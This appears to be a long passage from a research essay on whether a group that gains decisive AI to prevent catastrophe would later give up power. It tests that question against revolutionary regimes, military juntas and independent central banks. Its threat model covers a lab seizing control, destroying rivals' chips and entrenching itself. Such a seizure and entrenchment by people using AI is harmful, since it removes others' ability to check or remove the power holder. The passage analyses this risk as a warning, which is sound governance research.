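Iran is a recent and literal case of self-succession. Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that his son Mojtaba had the post a week later. In July, *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions and that Mojtaba had not yet been seen in public. By December, Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, judged that Mojtaba was consolidating power and that hardliners close to him were rising.

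In Cuba, Raúl Castro is 95 and holds no office, but *Raúl Castro in 2026, Cuba's Government Explained* (Santos, 2026) describes him as still anchoring the one-party state. *Delegados y diputados* (Cubadebate, 2026) shows that Miguel Díaz-Canel was still both president and party leader in early December. He told a Brazilian newspaper that the party does not take part in elections because its purpose is to lead the Revolution (Salinas, 2026, *Díaz-Canel Clarifies the Role of the Communist Party in Cuba's Political System*), so by his account voters cannot remove it.

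None of the eleven regimes that did end stepped down because it had finished the job for which it took power. The regimes in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan lost wars. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. The ruling parties of Nicaragua and Mexico lost elections and left office, the Mexican one after 85 years. The Soviet, Albanian and Yugoslav regimes fell in the general collapse of European communism. Two of the eleven later regained power. Nicaragua's Daniel Ortega won the presidency again in 2006 and later removed the limits on his re-election, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

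### How war made them last

Most of these regimes were very weak at first. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), an interview about their book, Way jokes that the Bolsheviks of 1917 barely controlled a few couches in a former girls' school. Weak rulers normally look for allies, as Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, did when he tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. Revolutionaries mostly made enemies instead. The Bolsheviks abolished private property and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts, and Fidel Castro tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America against the advice of the Soviet Union, his own protector.

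This was a reckless way to hold on to power. Levitsky and Way attribute it mainly to ideology, arguing that people who are certain that history is on their side will take risks that an ordinary dictator would not. The revolutionaries' measures threatened powerful groups at home and abroad, which fought back. A civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. The Bolsheviks fought the White Armies, which had British, French, Japanese and American support, and Castro faced an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

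Some regimes lost these wars. The rest came out of them much stronger, for reasons that Levitsky and Way group under three headings.

1. A cohesive elite. Leaders who expected to survive or die together rarely defected. Leon Trotsky despised Joseph Stalin and might have beaten him after Lenin fell ill. But he feared that a split would help Russia's foreign enemies, and he pledged loyalty to the group that had shut him out.
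2. A loyal coercive force. The old army had fallen apart, so the revolutionaries built a new one and put their own people in charge of it. Cuba's grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000. Stalin removed 90% of his top military officials in 1937 and 1938, and the army still did not turn on him.
3. The destruction of rival organisations. War gave the new rulers both an excuse and the means to get rid of competitors. The Bolsheviks wiped out the other socialist parties, and the civil war finished off the landowning class.

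The second has some statistical support. Lachapelle and colleagues find that, other things equal, the risk of a coup attempt was a little over 40% lower under revolutionary regimes. The third explains how some of these regimes survived disasters they had caused. China's Communists stayed in power after their policies caused a famine, in part because no organised force remained that could challenge them.

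These strengths fade at different speeds. According to Levitsky and Way, unity among leaders fades first, as the founders die and ambition replaces fear. Surveillance and party control of the army last longer. The willingness to shoot at crowds seems to weaken once the generation that fought the war is gone, which is partly why Soviet leaders struggled to get their forces to suppress protests in the late 1980s.

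Levitsky and Way concede that they cannot rule out a hidden third factor that produces both revolutions and durable regimes. But they point out that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which should make the next regime less durable. The wars may also have eliminated weak regimes without making the survivors any stronger. Way's account of the Chinese case counts against this. He thinks the Communists could easily have been annihilated in 1935, and that if history ran again we might never have heard of Mao.

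### The regimes that moderated and the regimes that died young

If war makes revolutionary regimes more durable, those that avoid it should be more fragile. Bolivia fits this pattern well. The Revolutionary Nationalist Movement took power there in 1952 and began radical reforms, but it scaled them back because it depended on the United States and had no other superpower behind it. It avoided a major war, never built a dependable army and left the trade unions strong. The army overthrew it after twelve years. Guinea-Bissau's rulers made peace with Portugal, the former colonial power, and at first their country looked more stable than Angola or Mozambique, where revolutionary governments were fighting insurgents. But the party split, a coup followed in 1980, and the regime fell in 1999, while the regimes in Angola and Mozambique are still in power.

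Nicaragua fits less neatly. The book groups it with the moderates, but its Sandinista rulers fought a long civil war against the American-backed Contras, and their army stayed loyal. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Levitsky emphasises that they had left the Catholic Church and private business intact. When the Sandinistas had to hold an election in 1990, the Church and business were able to organise an opposition that had seemed very weak, and it won. War had given the Sandinistas the first two sources of strength but not the third.

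Algeria also fits the theory poorly. Its leaders moderated early, and the regime has since gone through coups, mass protests and a civil war, yet it has lasted more than sixty years. The theory explains extreme cases better than intermediate ones.

Regimes that provoked a war and lost it are at the other extreme. The Hungarian Soviet Republic lasted a little over four months in 1919 before Romanian troops, with Allied backing, overthrew it. The Khmer Rouge took Cambodia in 1975, carried out a genocide, provoked a war with Vietnam, and lost power within four years. Levitsky and Way note that all four regimes that fell this way ruled small, exposed countries, but they say four cases are too few for a general rule.

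A revolutionary group that behaves recklessly therefore seems less likely to survive its first years but more likely to survive for generations. This weakens the hope that a reckless custodian of decisive AI would soon lose power.

### The Constituent Assembly

War helps explain how the Bolsheviks stayed in power, but they had decided to stay before the civil war was fully under way.

After the tsar fell in March 1917, almost every Russian party agreed that an elected Constituent Assembly should decide how the country would be governed. The Provisional Government kept postponing the election, and the Bolsheviks attacked it for the delay. When they overthrew that government in November, they called their own provisional as well and declared that it would rule until the Assembly met, an end condition that everyone could understand.

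They also let the election go ahead, and it began later that month. More than 40 million people voted. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mostly from peasants, won roughly 40% of the vote, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter.

Lenin then argued that the election result should not bind the revolution. He said the Socialist Revolutionaries had split since drawing up their candidate lists and their left wing now supported the Bolsheviks, so the lists misrepresented the voters. He also argued that a republic of soviets (elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants) was a higher form of democracy than any parliament, and that with armed enemies gathering, the revolution's interests came before an assembly's formal rights.

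The point about the lists was fair, and a new election could have addressed it. Lenin mentioned new elections, but he also demanded that the Assembly accept soviet power unconditionally, which would have settled the main question before anybody voted.

The Assembly met in Petrograd on January 18, 1918. That day troops fired on a march in its support and killed some of the marchers. The deputies refused to endorse the government's programme, and the Bolsheviks walked out. Before dawn the next morning, the commander of the guard told the chairman to end the session because his men were tired. The deputies returned later that day and found the building locked. At the end of the month a congress of soviets deleted the references to the Assembly from the government's decrees.

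All of this took about ten weeks. The Bolsheviks kept the easier part of their promise by holding the vote, but broke the part that would have required them to give up power. Nobody else had both the authority to rule that the condition for handing over power had been met and the force to enforce that ruling. Some of the deputies set up a rival government on the Volga that summer, but by then the dispute had become a civil war.

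A custodian might promise, perhaps sincerely, to hold decisive AI only until a legitimate international body exists to take it over. But some members of any real body would probably strike the custodian as reckless. The custodian could then raise the same sort of objections as Lenin, some of them possibly correct: that the procedure was flawed, that its own arrangements represented humanity better, and that the danger was too great for formalities.

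### Revolutions that the count leaves out

The researchers began with a list of autocracies, so their sample could not include a revolution that led straight to elected government. Levitsky says in the interview that social revolutions always produced authoritarian regimes in the twentieth century, and that this is a finding rather than a matter of definition. That may well be true, but a search among autocracies can't establish it. The definition also accounts for much of the result, because it requires rulers who try to transform society by force, which Levitsky and Way themselves regard as incompatible with liberal democracy.

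This leaves out cases like Costa Rica. In 1948 its congress annulled a presidential election, and José Figueres, a landowner, led an armed revolt and won a short civil war. His junta ruled by decree for eighteen months, nationalised the banks and abolished the army. In November 1949 it handed power to Otilio Ulate, the winner of the annulled election. Figueres won the presidency in an ordinary election four years later. He had a mission and a victorious force of his own, but he left when his agreed term ended. Unlike the Bolsheviks, he also had a specific person waiting to take over, and he never tried to overturn the whole social order.

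Other scholars define revolution more broadly. Mark Beissinger, a political scientist who studies mass urban uprisings, counts irregular regime changes that popular movements bring about, whether or not they transform society. His definition includes the falls of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia in 2011. In such cases protesters removed a ruler but left most of the state intact, so the winners did not acquire an army of their own. Corazon Aquino, whom the Philippine protests brought to power, at first ruled without a legislature under a temporary constitution. Voters approved a permanent one in 1987, and she left office when her term ended in 1992.

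Including these cases would reduce the share of revolutions that end in entrenchment, probably by a lot, but it would not show that revolutions end well. The World describes democracies born of revolution as fragile, and Tunisia's lasted about a decade before its elected president suspended parliament. But fragility is a different failure from entrenchment, and a new group is often responsible for it.

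Levitsky and Way also exclude rebels who won power by force but did not try to remake society, such as those who took over Uganda and South Sudan, though they observe that regimes like these are often robust too. A custodian that used force for a limited purpose might have more in common with these rebels than with the Bolsheviks. A wider definition could therefore raise or lower the base rate, depending on which cases it adds.

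### How much does a custodian resemble a revolutionary party?

The table compares the two on the eight features.

| Feature | Revolutionary party | Custodian | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Seized it as the old state collapsed | Built the AI inside a working state, or received it from one | No |
| Task | Remaking society, with no natural end | Stopping dangerous AI, perhaps with no natural end | Partly |
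| End date or condition | Often none; the Bolsheviks named one and ignored it | Probably a condition that it judges itself | Partly |
| Who can remove it | Hardly anyone, after it has destroyed its rivals | Boards and governments, while they can still enforce a decision | Not at first |
| Need for cooperation | Soldiers, party members and food from peasants | Staff, chips, electricity and a tolerant government | Partly |
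| Organised enemies | Nearly always | Rival labs and states, if it uses force | Depends on its methods |
| Cohesion and ideology | Strong | Strong in some labs, weaker in a coalition | Often |
| Scope of its power | General rule | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more | Partly |

A safety-motivated group most resembles a revolutionary party in how its members may think. Revolutionaries believe they are saving people from a catastrophe or an injustice so great that it justifies breaking ordinary rules. They also tend to believe the chance will soon pass. Lenin told his party in September 1917 that history would not forgive them if they failed to take power now. Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act also depends on acting before it is too late. The resemblance isn't evidence for or against either belief. A group that holds such a belief will find it hard to hand power to people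 who don't share it, as the Bolsheviks found with the Constituent Assembly.

The circumstances are much less alike. A revolution brings huge numbers of people into politics, and the party can then use them to run a new state. A lab has a few thousand employees, most of whom specialize in software. It could not staff the police or the courts of even a small country, which ought to limit how far its remit grows, at least as long as it needs people for such work. A custodian also doesn't need to change who owns the land or how people worship. If it wants only to prevent one kind of technology, it threatens far fewer people than the Bolsheviks did.

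So the 71% figure, or the corrected 65%, is more useful as a warning about one path to entrenchment, in which a custodian makes violent enemies, defeats them and comes to believe that stepping down would be suicidal. It should not be used as the probability that a custodian would entrench itself.

### Would stopping rival AI projects provoke the same resistance?

Levitsky and Way argue that a new government meets resistance when it attacks the vital interests of powerful groups or the way of life of large ones. Stopping AI projects would certainly attack the interests of powerful groups, because it would destroy investments and take from other states a technology they may regard as essential to their defence. Ordinary people would lose some products and services, but probably not their farms or churches. The foreign attacks on revolutionary Russia and Iran therefore seem a better model for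 the resistance than a peasant uprising.

If a custodian burned chips in other countries, their governments would regard it as an attack, whatever the explanation. A treaty that paid companies to stop, and let other states inspect the custodian in return, might provoke little more than lawsuits and smuggling. This supports Critch's view that a pivotal process would make fewer enemies than a pivotal act. The Bolivian case suggests that a pivotal process might also leave the custodian easier to remove, because the custodian would have no war to unite its members and no excuse to crush its critics.

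The analogy is weaker if the AI is decisive. Revolutionary regimes became hard and united through long wars that they might have lost. A group whose AI could quickly disable every rival would not fight such a war, and its members might soon start quarrelling. By the theory's logic, it would then be a soft regime like Guinea-Bissau's.

But Guinea-Bissau's rulers were vulnerable because other people still had guns and organisations. A custodian would start with the strongest means of coercion in the world, and would first eliminate its competitors in AI, the only field where anyone could match it. The Bolsheviks needed a civil war to reach a comparable position. Courts, legislatures, newspapers, unions and churches might survive the custodian's takeover, and the Nicaraguan election suggests that they can matter even when the rulers have a loyal army, but only if the custodian still allows a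 vote and accepts the result.

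## Do soldiers who take power as guardians hand it back?

Soldiers who seize power often say when they will leave, which revolutionaries seldom do. Officers who overthrow a government typically announce that politicians have brought the country close to disaster, and that the army will restore order, hold elections and return to barracks. A safety-motivated group that took control of AI in an emergency would probably make a similar announcement. Military coups are therefore the precedent with the most explicit promises to leave, and researchers have checked many of them against what the officers then did.

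### How often soldiers promise to leave

Bermeo (2016) found in *On Democratic Backsliding* that promissory coups, whose leaders publicly promise elections and a return to democracy, were becoming more common while open-ended coups declined. Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) lists coups against democracies from 1958 to 2014 and classifies each by the formal statement its leaders made on taking power. Leaders promised a return to democracy in 7 of 21 coups before 1989 and in 11 of 13 after it. (The accompanying table lists 8 of 22 for the earlier period.) Leaders proclaimed revolutionary army rule in six of the earlier coups and none of the later ones.

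This classification is based on what the leaders said, and their later conduct varied a lot. Thailand's generals held an election fifteen months after their 2006 coup, and allies of the prime minister they had overthrown won it. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh took power in 1994, won an election two years later and stayed until 2017, when neighbouring states sent in troops after he had lost another election. Bermeo's list also leaves out coups against dictators, such as those in Portugal and Mali, which led to two of the best-known handovers.

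### What happened after the coups

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) examined more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Before the end of the Cold War, most successful coup leaders kept power. After 1990, 74% of coups led to competitive elections within five years. That figure comes from a draft, and the abstract of the published version, *Coups and Democracy* (2013), says only that most coups after 1991 had this result.

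They attribute the change largely to foreign aid. When the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries lost the main alternative to Western donors, who had begun to insist on elections. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup than other countries did, but only once the Cold War was over.

In their model, keeping power is worth 1 to the coup leaders, but they succeed in keeping it only with probability p, and get nothing if they fail. If they hold an election, they get the policies that the median voter wants, which are worth v to them, between 0 and 1. So they try to stay if p is greater than v, and hold an election if p is smaller.

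Suppose officers value the present government's policies at 0.2 and the voters' preferred policies at 0.6, on a scale where keeping power themselves is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. They think a coup has an even chance of success and would leave them with a 40% chance of holding on to power. If it succeeded, they would call an election, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The coup is worth attempting, because half of 0.6 is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 they get now. Goemans and Marinov call this a guardian coup. The officers don't need to be selfless, as long as they and the voters dislike the same government.

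Under the model, the 74% may also partly reflect who chooses to launch a coup. Goemans (2014) explains in *A coup for democracy?* that plotters who expect to have to hold an election will not act if they like the voters' views even less than the government's. Donor pressure should therefore discourage the plotters who would least want to give up power, and the number of coups did fall after 1992.

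But a coup leader can hold an election and stay in power by running and winning. A 2023 article in The Conversation, by a political scientist who had studied the question with Justin Hoyle of the University of Florida, distinguishes juntas that withdrew from those that rigged the next election for their own candidate. Juntas withdrew after half of 32 coups since 1989, meaning that they neither took part in the next election nor interfered in it. The two researchers also examined 12 transitions in five countries and found that the reason for the coup mattered most to whether the junta withdrew. If the whole army felt threatened by a loss of territory, public disorder or cuts to its own benefits, it backed the junta, which could then stay in power. If only some officers had a grievance, staying in power risked splitting the army.

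They found no clear effect of dependence on aid, which seems to contradict Goemans and Marinov. Both may be right, since donors might be able to make a junta hold an election but not make it lose. The finding about motives is discouraging for custodians, because the whole group would feel threatened by AI.

Even juntas that give up power tend to do so slowly. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories following military coups d'état* (2025) puts the average time to return to civilian rule at four years, about twice as long as many juntas promise.

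Individual coup leaders often fall sooner. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) reports that fewer than half are still in power after two years and fewer than a quarter after six. Many lose power to other soldiers, so a short stay is weak evidence that a leader left willingly. In the paper's own data for 1950 to 2019, countries were about as likely to become more democratic after a coup as to become less so. Coups that coincided with large nonviolent campaigns tended to lead toward democracy, while successful coups without such campaigns tended to lead away from it.

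Dahl and Gleditsch give Portugal as an example. Officers who wanted to end the country's colonial wars overthrew its dictatorship in April 1974. Some of them were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared that a Marxist dictatorship would follow. Anti-communist demonstrations in 1975 strengthened the moderate officers, and an elected government took office in 1976. The officers still kept a council that could veto laws until 1982, so the handover was incomplete for six years. Dahl and Gleditsch also cite research showing that half of the democracies that follow coups fail within ten years.

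### Why armies give up power

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes in power between 1946 and 2010. They sort the regimes mainly by whether a ruling party, a royal family, the military as an institution, or one person (a personalist regime) controls policy, appointments and the security forces. Military regimes failed most often, at about 13% a year, a rate at which half would be gone within five years. Monarchies failed at about 2% a year, and revolutionary regimes also fail far less often than military ones.

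The 13% includes juntas that other officers or rebels overthrew, so how military regimes end is more informative. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) compares the three most common types.

| | Military | Ruling party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes that force brought down | 43% | 64% | over 90% |
| Failed regimes that gave way to democracy | nearly 62% | under 45% | 36% |
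| Transitional elections in which the old rulers ran | 19% | 83% | 78% |

Military rulers lose power fastest, even though they have the weapons, and Geddes and colleagues explain this by what officers want. Most officers have spent their lives in the army, and they often care more about its unity than about running the country. Governing threatens that unity because it gives them political questions to disagree about. One faction may want to stay in government and another to leave, but each would rather go along with the other than fight fellow soldiers. So if a crisis makes one powerful faction determined to leave, the rest will often follow. They lose relatively little by leaving, because they can return to barracks and keep their ranks, salaries and weapons.

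Leaders of military regimes also fare better when a democracy replaces them than when another autocracy does. 63% of those replaced by a democracy escaped death, prison and exile, compared with 37% of those replaced by a new autocracy. Geddes and colleagues do not adjust these figures for other differences between the cases, and leaders who negotiate their departure may already have had less to fear. Still, leaders who expect to be safe after leaving office have less reason to cling to power.

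### Juntas and strongmen

The figures for military regimes describe juntas in which other officers can restrain the leader. In Brazil, for example, the officer corps ruled from 1964 to 1985 and negotiated a new president every few years. The figures exclude military strongmen such as Idi Amin, who had many of Uganda's other officers murdered and rarely needed to bargain with the rest. Counting strongmen as well makes military rule look much more common. One dataset, which counts any autocrat who has ever worn a uniform, contains 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008, compared with 575 in the data of Geddes and colleagues.

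A leader usually becomes a strongman after the coup. At first he needs his colleagues, because anyone with a few hundred troops might be able to remove him. In a disciplined army, senior officers can credibly promise him their subordinates' loyalty in return for a share of power. In a divided army they can't, so he looks for support elsewhere, often by founding a civilian party, and plays the army's factions against one another. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one.

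Control over military careers also matters. General Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty after Chile's 1973 coup and controlled army promotions for 16 years, which let him build a very loyal force. Other juntas made their leader retire from active duty to prevent this.

An AI lab could face the same problem. A chief executive whom colleagues can dismiss is more like the head of a junta, while one who controls hiring, security and access to the strongest models is closer to a strongman. The lab might look collegial when it acquired decisive AI and be under one person's control two years later.

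### Governments that the count leaves out

The data also leave out some soldiers who kept their promise to hand back power. Geddes and colleagues have a separate category for provisional governments whose task is to oversee a transition to democracy, so a junta that takes power, organises an election and leaves promptly may never count as a military regime. If, for example, 50 juntas settled into power and another 25 acted as caretakers and left on time, studying only the first 50 would omit 25 kept promises, a third of all cases. The data also miss any junta that comes and goes within a calendar year, as the list behind the count of revolutionary regimes does.

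Putting strongmen in another category has the opposite effect. If a junta's leader escapes his colleagues' control, the regime may count as personalist rather than military, though mixed cases stay in the military figures. This removes some of the worst broken promises from those figures. For both reasons, the 62% does not measure the chance that soldiers who promise to leave will do so. The finding that juntas withdrew after half of 32 coups comes closer, but the sample is small and includes juntas that promised nothing.

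### Two promises in Mali

Mali's army has kept one promise to give up power and broken another. Moussa Traoré had ruled the country since a coup in 1968. In March 1991, as Goemans and Marinov recount, his government refused demands for reform and fired at protesters. Officers under Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested him on March 26 and promised to hand power to an elected government.

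Touré's transitional committee had more civilians than soldiers, and a civilian became prime minister. That summer a national conference of parties, unions and other groups drafted a constitution, which voters approved in January 1992. The timetable slipped by several months, partly because of a rebellion in the north. But Touré did not run for president, and Alpha Oumar Konaré won the election in April and took office in June. The transition took less than fifteen months. Touré returned to politics as a civilian, won the presidency in 2002, and was overthrown in another coup in 2012, shortly before his final term was due to end.

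The second promise followed the coup of August 18, 2020, when officers led by Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta after months of protest. Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) reports that the transition was supposed to last eighteen months. A retired officer, Bah Ndaw, became interim president, with Goïta as his deputy. In May 2021 Ndaw announced a cabinet that left out two members of the junta, and Goïta had him arrested and took his place.

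Goïta's government then missed the election due in February 2022. West African states imposed sanctions, and lifted them after the government promised a presidential election for February 2024. It postponed that election too. In July 2025 an unelected legislature gave Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election. Journal du Mali's *Constitution : 3 ans après, le retour aux urnes en question* (2026) notes that the constitution voters approved in 2023 still exists alongside a transition with no fixed end. Goïta still held the title President of the Transition when he met his military chiefs on November 24, 2026, according to Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026).

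Both coups followed large protests, so protest alone can't explain the difference. In 1991 civilians had a majority on the transitional committee and helped write the rules for the handover. After the 2020 coup, soldiers shared power with civilians but could remove them, and did so as soon as the civilians tried to choose their own cabinet. The second junta was also fighting jihadist insurgents, an emergency with no obvious end. A custodian could easily repeat this pattern if it appointed an outside board to supervise it but could still dismiss that board in practice.

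### The record since 2020

Soldiers took power in five other countries in West and Central Africa between 2021 and 2023. None of the six juntas has handed power to anyone outside the ruling group.

| Country | Leader and year | Early promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Assimi Goïta, 2020 | Transition of 18 months | Still in power, with no election date |
| Burkina Faso | Ibrahim Traoré, 2022 | Elections by June 2024 | Put off the end of the transition to 2029 |
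| Niger | Abdourahamane Tchiani, 2023 | Transition of at most three years | Took a five-year term in 2025 without an election |
| Chad | Mahamat Déby, 2021 | Transition of 18 months | Won an election in May 2024 |
| Gabon | Brice Oligui Nguema, 2023 | Election in August 2025 | Held it early, in April 2025, and won |
| Guinea | Mamady Doumbouya, 2021 | Civilian rule by the end of 2024 | Won an election in December 2025 |

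In Gabon, Oligui Nguema clearly succeeded himself without overstaying, since he held the election ahead of schedule and officially won more than 90% of the vote. Guinea's transitional charter had barred junta members from running, but a new constitution removed that ban in 2025. Traoré has gone furthest in abandoning the promise. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (2026) reports that in April he told people to forget about democracy. Amoussou's *Burkina Faso : l'Union africaine exhorte à la tenue d'élections après la Transition* (2026) reports that the head of the African Union's commission nevertheless asked for elections at the end of the transition when he visited in July.

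Thurston (2025), in *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?*, suggests several reasons why a popular coup leader might avoid an election he could probably control. An uncertain timetable keeps rivals off balance, and an open-ended transition supports the claim that the times are exceptional. An election might produce a surprisingly strong opponent, and it raises the question of term limits. Coup leaders can also usually call an election later if it suits them. Thurston notes that Déby and Oligui Nguema, both close relatives of the previous president with top generals behind them, may have felt safer holding elections.

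These six cases are not independent tests, because the countries are close together and their leaders watch and help one another. But they show how much the 74% figure depended on the 1990s. According to Inclusive Peace's *Praetorianism on the march in the Sahel*, juntas there have ended security cooperation with France, expelled a United Nations peacekeeping mission and found new partners in Russia, China and Turkey. If dependence on Western donors pushed earlier juntas into elections, we should expect fewer elections once other partners are available. The recent record therefore fits Goemans and Marinov's theory better than their headline figure.

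### What would an AI lab's barracks be?

The table compares a junta with a custodian on the eight features.

| Feature | Military junta | Custodian | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Seized it with weapons the state had entrusted to it | Built the AI, or received it from a state | Partly, for a state project |
| Task | Ending an emergency | Ending an emergency that may have no natural end | Yes, at first |
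| End date or condition | Often a date, which it can postpone | Probably a condition that it judges itself | Partly |
| Who can remove it | Mostly other officers | Boards and governments, while they can still enforce a decision | Partly |
| Need for cooperation | Soldiers, officials and often foreign money | Staff, chips, electricity and a tolerant government | Yes, for now |
| Organised enemies | Sometimes insurgents or the politicians it removed | Rival labs and states, if it uses force | Depends on its methods |
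| Cohesion and ideology | Strong discipline, but political factions | Strong in some labs, weaker in a coalition | Partly |
| Scope of its power | General rule | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more | Partly |

The strongest similarities between a junta and an AI custodian are the emergency, the promise to leave, and control of a force that nobody else can match. A junta is a better match than a revolutionary party for a custodian that wants to deal with one danger and leave the rest of society alone. But in Goemans and Marinov's model, juntas hold elections when they doubt that they can keep power without them. Decisive AI would make keeping power almost certain, so a custodian would gain from letting voters choose only if it expected to like their choice almost as much as its own.

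Factional pressure might also be weaker in a lab. Officers who want to leave government can't easily take their regiments with them, so the army has to settle the argument. Unhappy lab staff can resign, and those who remain may be the most determined to keep control. If the lab has already stopped its rivals, staff could no longer put pressure on it by threatening to join one.

The largest difference between soldiers and AI custodians is that soldiers can give up office and still have a profession, in an army as strong as it was before. A custodian's power is the AI itself, so giving up power would mean giving up the work that brought the group together. The nearest equivalent to returning to the barracks would be going back to ordinary business, such as selling weaker models, doing research, or operating the powerful AI on someone else's orders. Staff would need to know in advance that they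 would keep their jobs and savings.

They might also want legal protection. General Salou Djibo took power in Niger in February 2010, and no member of his junta ran in the presidential election held early the next year. But as Goemans notes, Djibo first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. A lab that had broken into its rivals' computers or destroyed their chips would probably ask for immunity too. Granting it would make it easier for the lab to give up power, though it might also encourage the next group to try something similar.

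Having a barracks to return to also makes it easier for soldiers to take power again. Mauritania's junta took power in 2005 and handed it to an elected president two years later. In 2008 the president tried to dismiss several generals, including Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had helped lead the first coup. Abdel Aziz overthrew him and won the presidency the following year. A lab that handed over its authority but kept a working copy of its AI could retake power in much the same way. Its people would need a safe way back to ordinary work, but without the AI. Soldiers who return to barracks almost never agree to give up their weapons. José Figueres, who abolished Costa Rica's army before he left office, is a rare example of a victor who gave up his military force.

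## Do central banks show that delegated expert power can stay limited?

A legislature makes a central bank independent by passing a law that gives a committee of experts control of interest rates, sets them a goal such as stable prices, and protects them from dismissal over decisions that politicians dislike. People who are hopeful about AI custodians like this example because the experts are powerful, have a technical mission, and leave office when their terms end.

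### Why politicians give this power away

Politicians have a reason to misuse interest rates. Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025) quotes a 2010 warning from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), that politicians may press a central bank to overstimulate the economy. The extra jobs help in an election campaign but soon disappear, while the inflation remains.

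The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the problem can arise even when a government means well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of inflation above what people expected brings a benefit of 4, because surprised employers hire more workers, while inflation of π percent does a harm of π²/2. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best by breaking it and letting inflation reach 4%, where the benefit is 16 and the harm is 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% and set wages to match. Keeping the promise would now do a harm of 16 through lost jobs, so the government chooses 4% inflation, which does a harm of 8 and surprises nobody. Zero inflation would have done no harm if people had believed the promise.

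In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff, another economist, proposed to remedy this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation twice the weight the public does would choose 2% inflation, and the public's loss would be only 2. A banker who cared only about inflation would choose zero, but Rogoff advised against going that far because that banker would do nothing about unemployment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

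Experience seems to support the theory. In a 2026 speech, an official of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, blamed the inflation of the 1970s largely on political pressure. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, finds that greater legal independence goes with lower inflation across 186 countries, though she did not design the comparison to show causation.

A safety-motivated group's promise to step down has the same weakness as a government's promise to keep inflation low. The group benefits from making the promise while it needs other people's trust, and from breaking it once it has decisive AI. The remedy in the theory of central bank independence is to put someone else in charge of keeping the promise, which a lab's voluntary commitments don't do.

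### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has examined when elected politicians may legitimately hand power to people whom voters can't remove. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise is not a good enough reason, because experts could publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. He thinks the best reason is that a government needs to make a believable promise about a goal that the public widely shares.

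Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, gives three tests for whether to delegate at all:

- The public broadly agrees on the purpose.
- The government has trouble committing itself to that purpose.
- The experts won't have to make big choices about who gets what, or about basic values.

Under further rules on how to delegate, the legislature should set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor. A committee should decide by one vote per member, publish the principles it will follow, and interfere with people's freedom no more than the goal requires. It should also be open enough for the legislature to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. Politicians should settle in advance what happens if the experts reach the limits of their powers in an emergency. They might temporarily extend those powers.

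Preventing an AI catastrophe does well on the second test, since a state that promised not to race for stronger AI would be tempted to break its word. It is less certain to pass the first, because although hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, people disagree about how likely one is and how much they should give up to avoid it. The third test is the hardest to pass, because whoever decides which companies and countries may build advanced AI is also distributing wealth and military strength. A legislature or treaty could make those decisions beforehand and leave the custodian to enforce them.

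The custodian's performance would also be hard to monitor. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see when a central bank misses its target. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would look the same whether the custodian had prevented one or had only restricted harmless projects.

Tucker has a similar complaint about bank supervision, which many central banks also carry out. Supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so outsiders can't judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. A custodian of secret AI models would be more like these supervisors than like the committee that sets interest rates.

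### Charters with an end date

Congress gave the first two American central banks charters that expired after twenty years. It chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and declined to renew the charter in 1811, when the vice president broke a tie in the Senate by voting against renewal. It chartered the Second Bank in 1816. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal in 1832 and the next year began to put the government's deposits in other banks.

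Nicholas Biddle, the Second Bank's president, fought back by calling in loans and restricting credit, partly in the hope that the distress would force Congress to renew the bank's charter. Businesses failed, many people blamed Biddle, and the federal charter lapsed in 1836, though the bank continued for a few years under a Pennsylvania charter. A pessimist about custodians would expect them to behave as Biddle did, but he lost because his economic power gave him no way to override the politicians.

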